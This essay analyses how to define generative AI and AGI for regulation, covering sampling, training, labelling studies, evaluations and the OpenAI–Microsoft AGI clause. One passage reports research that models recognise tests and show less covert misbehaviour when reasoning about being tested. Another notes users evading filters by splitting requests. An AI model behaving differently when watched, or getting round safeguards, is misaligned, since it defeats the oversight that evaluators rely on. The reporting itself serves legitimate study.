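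Operators can adjust how often less likely tokens are drawn with a setting called *temperature*. If *p* is a token's original probability and *T* is the temperature, the software raises each *p* to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose only three words have any real chance of following "She poured a glass of", with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so these become 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing each by their total, 0.54, gives new probabilities of about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

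| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 70% | 91% | 52% | 100% |
| wine | 20% | 7% | 28% | 0% |
| milk | 10% | 2% | 20% | 0% |

A low temperature suits tasks such as copying the date from an invoice, and a higher one suits tasks such as suggesting ten names for a café. One unlikely draw can change the rest of the answer, because every later token depends on it. If the software draws "wine", for example, the next sentence is more likely to be about a party.

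### Why answers vary even without sampling

The same question often gets different answers even at temperature 0, when the software always takes the most probable token. The company Thinking Machines Lab traced the cause in September 2025, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to split up the additions depends on the size of the batch. Because the batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment, other users' requests can change a user's answer, even though their text is not used to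 produce it.

The differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. The researchers asked an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

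After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers matched. The fix made the model slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better version of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how engineers then built the method into a widely used server program. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips also change answers, especially in models that reason at length, where an early rounding difference can change all the reasoning that follows.

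Generative models are not inherently random, because an operator willing to spend the extra resources can make one deterministic. A law that defined generative AI by its variable output would therefore be regulating a setting that operators can change.

### From likely text to completed tasks

After pre-training, developers usually continue next-token training on examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions followed by good answers. They then use reinforcement learning.

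In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a chatbot's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. People can't rate millions of answers, so engineers commonly train a second model to estimate which answer a person would choose. This second model is an ordinary predictive model, and its estimates help train the chatbot.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses tasks that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. Suppose the model writes eight versions of a program and two pass. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each result, so each passing attempt scores 0.75 and each failing one −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less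 probable. Over many tasks, the model becomes more likely to use approaches that tend to lead to a pass.

One such habit is writing out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground, and stays dry until drowned. A model that did not reason in steps answered "a sugar cube". A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and settled on a coffee bean. Training on checkable tasks also improves agents.

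Reinforcement learning changes what a language model's probabilities mean. In a base model, a 70% probability for "water" is an estimate of how often people's writing would continue with that word. After reinforcement learning, the probability partly reflects which responses scored well in training, so nobody can check it against what people wrote.

Many image generators work by removing noise, which looks like random speckle. In training, the computer adds noise to a picture and the model learns to estimate what was added. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, while the user's description guides each step. Different starting noise produces a different picture.

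### Is the difference prediction versus content?

A language model predicts at every step of its writing, although people usually say that predictive AI predicts and generative AI creates content. A base model even meets the definition of a predictive model, since engineers fit it to past cases and it estimates one defined outcome, the next token. It produces an essay only because software repeatedly draws a token from the model's estimates and adds it to the model's input.

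The contrast does reflect how people use the output. A default probability is a prediction about Dana that may turn out to be wrong, whereas a poem doesn't predict anything. But the same model can be used for both. If the lender gives a chatbot Dana's file and asks it to answer "likely" or "unlikely" to default, the lender is using generated text to score her credit.

Training method doesn't cleanly separate generative from predictive systems either. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned by filling in randomly hidden words. This training was self-supervised, like a chatbot's, but BERT does not write fluent text. The range of tasks a system can do also doesn't separate the two groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because people can adapt it to many tasks. The music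 generator Suno creates content, but in only one medium.

The legal scholars and computer scientists Jennifer Wang, Andrew Selbst, Solon Barocas and Suresh Venkatasubramanian cited BERT as a hard case for their own definition in a footnote to their 2025 draft, *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*. In the version they published in 2026, they replaced "predictive" and "generative" with "task-specific" and "general-purpose".

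By changing the terms, they in effect concede that most of their argument never depended on the type of output. Even in the draft, the most important feature of a "generative" system was that nobody had trained it for a specific task. A chatbot that the lender adapts for credit scoring counted as generative there, although its output is a prediction. The new terms describe that position better but make the boundary less clear, because no particular number of tasks makes a system general, whereas one can usually tell whether it writes text. Wang, Selbst and colleagues accept in their conclusion that some of the differences are matters of degree.

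### Four reasons why older controls fit badly

Notice, stated reasons, appeals and audits developed as controls on systems that help institutions make decisions about people. Wang, Selbst and colleagues give four reasons these controls work less well for general-purpose models.

A general-purpose generative model has no single purpose to regulate. Software for hiring, lending and screening tenants raises much the same worries about fairness and explanation, so one set of principles can cover all three. A general-purpose model may screen job applicants, but it may also write a children's story, which might not suit a child, or draft a contract, with a risk of invented case law or leaked client secrets, or write code with security holes. These uses share little beyond the model's technical features, such as its size or the amount of computation that went into it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues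 warn that rules based on such features will be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

One objection to regulating applications rather than models is that some of a model's faults appear in every product that people build on it. If a model readily produces instructions for culturing a dangerous pathogen, correcting it once takes far less work than policing thousands of applications. The objection is strong when the danger lies in what the model can do for anyone who asks, but much weaker for the children's story, because the model's developer can't know who the readers will be. Wang, Selbst and colleagues themselves allow for technical rules as a last resort against severe harms.

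A general-purpose model also has no fixed task to test against. An independent team could score the hospital sepsis tool, but a chatbot has no equivalent score. Evaluators instead test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that look little like people's actual requests. The test format can also change the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and that results in one format don't reliably predict the size of the gap in another. Wang, Selbst and colleagues criticise S.B. 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, on these grounds. The bill would have made developers assess whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm before they released it, without knowing how anyone would use it.

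A generative model can be tested in the ordinary way once someone chooses a use for it. A hospital that wants a language model to summarise discharge letters, for example, can take 200 old letters, have doctors write down what each summary must contain, and count the omissions. It would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model or a member of staff rewrote the instructions. Generative models are therefore not untestable, but the paper makes a narrower claim, which concerns tests of the model in isolation.

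The third reason is that general-purpose models have brought in areas of law that hardly concerned a credit score:

- **Copyright.** The New York Times alleges that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on its articles. Generated output can also resemble a protected work closely, whereas a default probability copies nobody's prose.
- **Defamation.** People have sued over false statements that chatbots generated about them.
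- **Impersonation.** Fraudsters have cloned real people's voices for automated phone calls.
- **Weapons knowledge.** A model might bring together scattered literature on biological or chemical weapons for someone who lacks the expertise, although that person would still need materials and a laboratory.

Each area has its own doctrines and experts, and Wang, Selbst and colleagues doubt that a single AI framework could replace them. But most of these disputes arise because the systems produce content, and have little to do with how broad their abilities are. A program that only clones voices is as task-specific as a credit-scoring model, yet it is ideal for impersonation. The draft's old label, "generative", therefore fits the argument better than the 2026 terms do. Only the concern about weapons depends much on a model's broad knowledge, and even a narrow model trained on biological data might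 be enough to raise it.

The last reason is that many firms may develop and adapt the same model. A bank and its supplier typically build a credit score together, and both know what it is for. Suppose instead that a company in one country publishes a model, a second firm *fine-tunes* it (trains it further) on medical conversations, a third builds it into an app, and the app advises a patient to take the wrong dose. The original developer may say that it could not have foreseen this, and foreseeability usually limits legal liability. Courts don't hold telephone makers responsible for crimes that people plan by phone. Under American product law, the supplier of a component is generally liable only if the component was defective or the supplier played a substantial role in building it into the product. This rule depends on being able to tell the component from the product. Fine-tuning alters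 the model itself, so a court would have to work out which firm's changes produced the bad advice.

Yet the law has long dealt with harms that involve several parties. In product liability, an injured person can often sue everyone in the chain of sale and leave them to settle who pays. Large developers are also few, and they keep control over the systems they release. Wang, Selbst and colleagues accept all of this and do not want to exempt upstream companies. Their remaining concern is mainly expense, since long disputes over who changed what favour the party with more lawyers, which is rarely an injured patient.

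### Labels on synthetic content

Lawmakers have responded with controls on the content and on the companies that make the models. The most visible control is labelling. Some platforms ask users to declare AI content. Others read signed *metadata*, which the generating tool attaches to a file to record its origin. Developers can also embed a *watermark*, a pattern in the content that software can detect but people can't see.

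The EU's labelling rules took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), they cover deepfakes and text on matters of public interest if no person has reviewed the text, and they require chatbots to tell users that they are not human. A California law that requires public detection tools came into force on the same day. According to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), systems already on the European market had a later deadline, 2 December, for making their content detectable.

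Early compliance has been poor. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, an August 2026 investigation with the human rights organisation WITNESS, found no dedicated public detector at seven of 13 companies. Among the rest, only one company's detector recognised all the images its own tool had made.

Platforms do somewhat better, and they are improving. In late 2025 Indicator published 516 posts with AI images or videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled just under a third. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105. Labelling depends heavily on the tool that made the file. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* points out that LinkedIn, Pinterest and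 YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, so the system can work when both the toolmaker and the platform take part. But it is easy to defeat, because a screenshot removes the metadata.

Disclosing that an AI wrote a persuasive text does not seem to weaken its effect on readers. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Telling readers that an AI had written them made no significant difference to this effect, although 92% of those who saw a label about authorship believed it.

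In the week before the EU rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults in the UK talk live with a chatbot that argued for a policy and was instructed to hide that aim. Only the on-screen notice differed between participants.

| What participants saw | Average shift in opinion, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
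| A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label probably failed because 98 to 99% of participants knew without it that they were talking to an AI. They did not know what the chatbot was trying to achieve. The study used policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive and tested only one model, so the exact figures may not apply in other settings. A notice about a chatbot's aims also depends on the campaign disclosing them honestly.

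A more general warning may not be enough. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports on 2,610 people who used a chatbot that flattered them. A basic AI notice made no statistically detectable difference. Warnings about the flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. This may be because a general warning is easier to ignore than a quotation of the chatbot's instructions, but nobody has tested the two side by side.

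Labels have more effect on images, because viewers often can't tell whether an image is AI-generated. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people to judge true and false news posts with either AI-generated or human-made pictures. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, as lawmakers hope. They also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images. Participants had started to use the labels to judge whether the claims were true. If platforms label only half of their AI images, the other half may well gain credibility in the same way.

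Some labels warn directly that a post might mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research that compared these with labels about how a post was made. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that only disclosed AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the posts. A platform that wants to warn of deception has to find out whether a post is deceptive, which a watermark can't show.

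### Disclosing training data

Disclosing training data mainly addresses the copyright disputes. An illustrator can't object to a company's use of a drawing without knowing about it. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 designers, writers and programmers about three common demands: consent, credit and compensation. It found a gap between the protections these workers want and those that exist, and concluded that the three demands are harder to put into practice than they sound. American copyright law, for example, gives creators no general right to credit, though most other countries protect it strongly. Disclosure would help with all three demands but would not satisfy any of them by itself.

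There is little evidence on whether disclosure rules work, because companies have disclosed so little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a series of studies that found limited and inconsistent transparency about training data, and acknowledges that companies sometimes have trade secrets to protect. The EU now requires a public summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model. Such a summary may show that a company copied a whole website, but not whether it used a particular drawing.

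Secrecy about training data also makes test results less reliable. If the training text included the exam questions, a high score may reflect memorization, and outsiders who can't see the data have trouble ruling this out.

### Testing the model itself

Model evaluations are meant to establish, before release, what a model can do and how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between results in these tests and performance in real use. It attributes this gap to leaked test questions, outdated tests and tests that cover too narrow a set of tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also reports consistent gaps between what tests suggest agents can do and the jobs they perform reliably, and calls AI evaluation an immature field.

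Language models can often tell a test from real use, a newer problem that the older systems don't have. A sepsis score comes out the same whether the patient is real or part of a trial. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 language models. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which was which. On the same scale as the sepsis tool, where 0.5 is chance, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors.

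The experiment shows what models can recognise when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they act on the answer. Other work offers evidence on both points. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from mentioning that it might be in a test 20% of the time to 80% during training. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, who saw more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and less when they inserted reasoning about being in a test. A good result in a safety test may therefore partly reflect the model's recognition of the test.

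Evaluations are better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. If a model gives working instructions for an attack during a test, evaluators know it is capable of doing so, but a model that refuses or fails might still give them in other circumstances. Evaluations are therefore less useful to a regulator who wants to rely on them to approve a model's release.

### Duties on upstream developers

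Regulators increasingly direct their demands at the company that trained a model, because only that company holds the model's training data, its weights and the records of its tests. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August the EU's AI Office can require documents, obtain access to a general-purpose model for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines.

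Duties on developers are most effective while the developer runs the model on its own servers. The developer can then filter out dangerous requests and improve the filter when users get past it, as they sometimes do by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. A company that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download gives up most of that control. Other people can remove the safeguards and run the model without monitoring, and the company cannot recall the copies.

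## Artificial general intelligence as a category

AGI is defined by comparing systems with people, so a definition has to specify which people and which tasks. The main definitions differ on this, and the strongest systems of late 2026 meet some of them but not others.

"Artificial general intelligence" began as a loose term for AI much broader than the systems of the time. A 1997 definition, which the evaluation organisation METR reproduces, covers systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined the phrase in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. AI systems then did tasks such as filtering spam or reading postcodes, and few people needed a precise threshold for "general" because every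 system was far below it.

### Four places to draw the line

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter does not exclude physical work, so a system that beat every accountant and programmer might still fall short because it can't do jobs such as fitting a boiler. The threshold also changes as software improves. Once software drafts contracts for almost nothing, drafting contracts is no longer very valuable work, and the work people still do better makes up a larger share of the total value. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy.

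In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated how many tasks a system can do from how well it does them. They based their levels on the scale that engineers use to grade self-driving cars, as *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) explains. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a system at the top level outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. In the table reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), Deep Blue is listed as a narrow virtuoso system, and general virtuoso systems are listed as not yet built.

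The word "skilled" raises the standard considerably. The median adult can't translate Finnish, so almost any translation program beats the median adult, but beating the median person who knows Finnish is much harder. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) equates the "competent" level with median human performance on most cognitive tasks, which, read literally, is an easier standard. Morris and colleagues also left the list of tasks open. A system that beats the median skilled adult at 80 tasks out of 100 is AGI if "a wide range" means most tasks, but not if it means nearly all.

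*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each ability is divided into narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, carries 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for working out what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 7 out of 10 on reasoning, losing 2 points on induction and 1 on adapting to unstated rules.

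| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with limited flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
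| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of somebody met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil, and answer factual questions without inventing anything | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
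| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Only a score of 100% counts as AGI, and any total below that depends on how the ten abilities are weighted. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5 would fall from 57% to about 51%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They warn that a system could score 90% and still remember nothing from one day to the next, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability.

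*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions of AGI, credits Hendrycks and colleagues with fixing their list of abilities in advance, so that a developer can't quietly drop the ones its system lacks. But the paper finds that they leave open whether a system passes if it performs only when prompted. They also exclude physical skills. An older proposal, the "coffee test", would require a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

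Legg, now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, distinguishes two levels of AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes *minimal AGI* as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. *Full AGI* covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Legg also proposes a two-stage test. The system first has to pass a suite of typical human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system then search for weak points for months, and the system passes if they find none.

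### Where superintelligence begins

Superintelligence is a higher standard than any of these. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a system could match a well-educated adult at everything and still fall far short.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have tried to quantify "greatly". Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* quotes their definition, in which the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. If the median professional scores 100 and the best person scores 150, a superintelligence would need 250. This definition is hard to apply to most tests because they have a maximum mark, and an exam on which the best people already get full marks can't measure anything above them.

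*From AGI to ASI* treats the boundary as a matter of degree. It relies on a hypothetical measure by Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's performance across all the tasks a computer could in principle pose. Because scores on this measure form a continuum, the paper holds that researchers can discuss the route from AGI to superintelligence without fixing the exact score at which either begins, as long as the difference between the two is large.

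### Judging the strongest systems of late 2026

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also thought so. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test.

There is evidence on both sides. The news site Understanding AI reported that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic's AI, Claude, had found the proof. In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that the company's agents had completed unaided only 46% of research tasks that would take a competent colleague two to four hours, though this was twice the share in March.

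| Definition | Do the strongest systems meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No | Agents do not complete most half-day research tasks unaided, even at the company that builds them |
| "Emerging" AGI | Yes | They match unskilled people at a wide range of tasks |
| "Competent" AGI | Disputed | They excel at mathematics but are uneven at practical work |
| Ten-ability score of 100% | Not shown | Published tests do not cover every ability |
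| Legg's minimal AGI | No, in Legg's view | They still fail at some basic tasks |
| Efficient learning of new skills | Arguably yes | GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person in most unfamiliar puzzles |
| Superintelligence | No | They do not surpass people in nearly every field |

The Riemann proof affects few of these verdicts. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so proving a hypothesis that had been open for 167 years would add nothing to the ten-ability score. Minimal AGI doesn't require such a proof either, because most people can't prove theorems. The proof does count towards Legg's full AGI, although Alpöge guided much of Claude's approach.

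"Competent" AGI is the hardest level to judge. Todd concluded in early 2026 that AI had not reached it, because systems were worse than almost all people at jobs lasting more than a couple of days, navigating websites, dealing with scammers and learning from long experience. Parts of that list are now out of date. In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But results vary enormously by type of work. OpenAI's agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the tasks that involved writing code for running models, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Whether this record reaches the median depends on which tasks are counted.

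The researcher François Chollet defines AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into puzzle environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal itself. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that a top score would not prove AGI.

That test also raised the problem of what counts as "the system". Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, although the model itself was the same. A similar question arises about credit for discoveries. OpenAI has disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra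 to formalise and check it. AGI Society argues that abilities spread across several systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive as a society of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any single model. If so, tests of individual products could miss a group that would qualify as AGI when tested together.

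### Forecasts with their definitions attached

In November 2026, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%, the news aggregator Digg reported. He had put it at 50% in an earlier interview described by The Decoder, in which he expected full AGI three to six years after the minimal kind. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, expected AGI within two to three years as of October 2026, after saying three to five earlier in the year. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The proposed "Einstein Test" for it would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity.

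The two forecasts differ by years when compared under similar definitions of AGI. Hassabis's AGI is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to Legg's minimal AGI. If minimal AGI came at the end of 2027, Legg's interval would put full AGI between late 2030 and late 2033, whereas Hassabis's window runs from late 2028 to late 2029.

Both work for a company that gains from optimism about AI, which is a reason for caution, though recent history has weakened it. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while almost everyone else had expected too little. What leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18. The leaders' record on measurable questions can't settle whether they will be right about AGI, because there is no agreement on what would make an AGI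 forecast come true.

### Is the category usable?

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the concept gives researchers a false impression of agreement. Its main objection is that the goal is underspecified. If a goal is vague enough, no experiment can show that a project has missed it, and people can interpret almost any good result afterwards as progress. Even "general" has at least eight meanings in the literature the paper reviews, from the variety of tasks a system can do to whether its performance surprises people. The paper also criticises the economic definition for letting commercial incentives decide what research is worth doing. It recommends that researchers pursue many specific goals instead of one grand one.

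This argument is about research and does not automatically apply to law. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that privacy and fairness are also contested concepts, and that disagreement about a concept isn't inherently a fault. Courts can apply privacy law despite such disagreement because they can decide one dispute at a time and let the meaning of privacy develop. They would have far less room to do this if meeting a threshold for artificial general intelligence triggered duties for a whole system.

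The policy researcher Toner accepts that the term AGI was once useful but argues that it no longer is. When AGI was far off, it was a "fuzzy cloud" that everyone could point towards. If progress had been even, AI might have met all the definitions at about the same time. But abilities have developed so unevenly that today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others. Toner would rather name the milestone that matters, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

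Defenders reply that an inexact line can still guide preparation, which does not require knowing exactly when AGI will arrive. Todd, who also prefers more specific terms, argues that the human level matters because a system with narrower abilities than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, while one that could do nearly everything they do would be more like additional workers. Such a system could also do AI research and so speed up the development of its successors. The essays of the DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched in September 2026, start from the premise that interdisciplinary thinking is urgent because AGI is approaching. Constantin (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the institute's directors expect today's remaining gaps to close soon and list loss of control over future self-improving systems among the risks.

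In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the premise. They see no sudden change in the properties or effects of AI systems when AGI is reached, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI would give policymakers nothing to act on. They disagree with Todd mainly about how quickly the consequences would follow once machines reached human level, and better definitions can't settle that.

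The case for preparation seems sound, within limits. A finance ministry can plan for a sharp fall in office employment without deciding whether the cause counts as AGI. But that plan is based on the expected fall in employment, and the label adds little to it. If the ministry tells its teams only to prepare for "AGI", one may prepare for mass unemployment and another for a new scientific era.

### The contract that tried

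A law that attached duties to AGI would need a test that gives the same result whoever applies it, someone with the authority to apply it, and a date from which the duties run. A speed limit meets all three requirements, because the limit is a number, a police officer measures speed with a calibrated meter, and the relevant time is the moment of the reading.

OpenAI and Microsoft tried for almost seven years to use AGI as a threshold in a contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces this history from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights were to end once AGI existed. At first the only public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's charter, which didn't specify how anyone would determine that AGI had been achieved.

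The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial condition. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to The Decoder's report on documents obtained by The Information. This was closer to a usable test because profits can be counted, but the agreement required only the ability to generate them, which has to be forecast. Profit is also the wrong measure, since, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

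In October 2025 the companies supplied a tester. Under the new terms, which Microsoft (2025) summarised, OpenAI could declare AGI but an independent expert panel had to verify it. A great deal depended on the panel:

- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until verification or through 2030, whichever came first.
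- Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models made after AGI.

The announcement did not explain what standard the panel would apply. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI itself before any declaration, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, which the companies can measure more easily than AGI.

The clause has since lost its known effects. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement in which its payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause, though OpenAI did not say so outright in the announcement. Calendar dates and a cap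 now set the limits that AGI was supposed to set.

Two well-advised companies with billions at stake thus chose a date over a definition of AGI. Their choice suggests that AGI would work poorly as a legal threshold, but it is hardly conclusive, because both also had ordinary commercial reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI, for instance, wanted to sell through other cloud providers, which the amendment allows.

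### Could a statute do better?

The ten-ability score is the closest thing to a test. But Hendrycks and colleagues designed it so that anyone can grade a system by hand, and they expect graders to reach different totals, leaving readers to decide whose judgment is reasonable. That works in research, but a company facing a fine would dispute its score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes the psychological theory, which has an independent origin, from the later choices about how to adapt the tests to AI, weight them and certify the result. A legislature would have to give someone the power to make those choices. Developers would also be tempted to train on a fixed official test, but changing the questions repeatedly would make scores harder to compare.

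Legg's test guards against such coaching because teams of people look for weaknesses that no exam covers. It would need investigators with a legal right to inspect the system, and a rule for how many months of searching without finding a flaw are enough. Its larger drawback is that the verdict comes after the search, when the company may already have used the system internally for months or replaced it with a stronger one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

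A statute that imposed burdens on AGI would also change developers' incentives. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI under its contract with Microsoft, because verification would have ended its payments, so Microsoft needed a check against a premature claim. Under such a statute, every developer would have a reason to deny having built AGI, perhaps by pointing to one basic ability that its product lacks. Poor long-term memory would be enough to disqualify a product under the ten-ability definition.

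Many of the dangers a legislator might have in mind do not depend on AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define AI that can engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen, AI that can run sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI that can do all of AI research without people. Any of these could arrive before or after AGI. A duty to test for help with pathogens, for example, can start today and apply even to a model that falls short of AGI because it can't remember earlier conversations. Each ability needs its own test, which may be hard to build, but evaluators at least know what it should measure.

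The term "AGI" could still have a limited use in a statute that requires preparation for it. A legislature might require an agency to report every year on progress towards AGI, listing several definitions and the evidence under each. If the agency chose a poor definition, the report would be less useful, but the agency could correct it the following year.

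## Systems that pursue ends of their own

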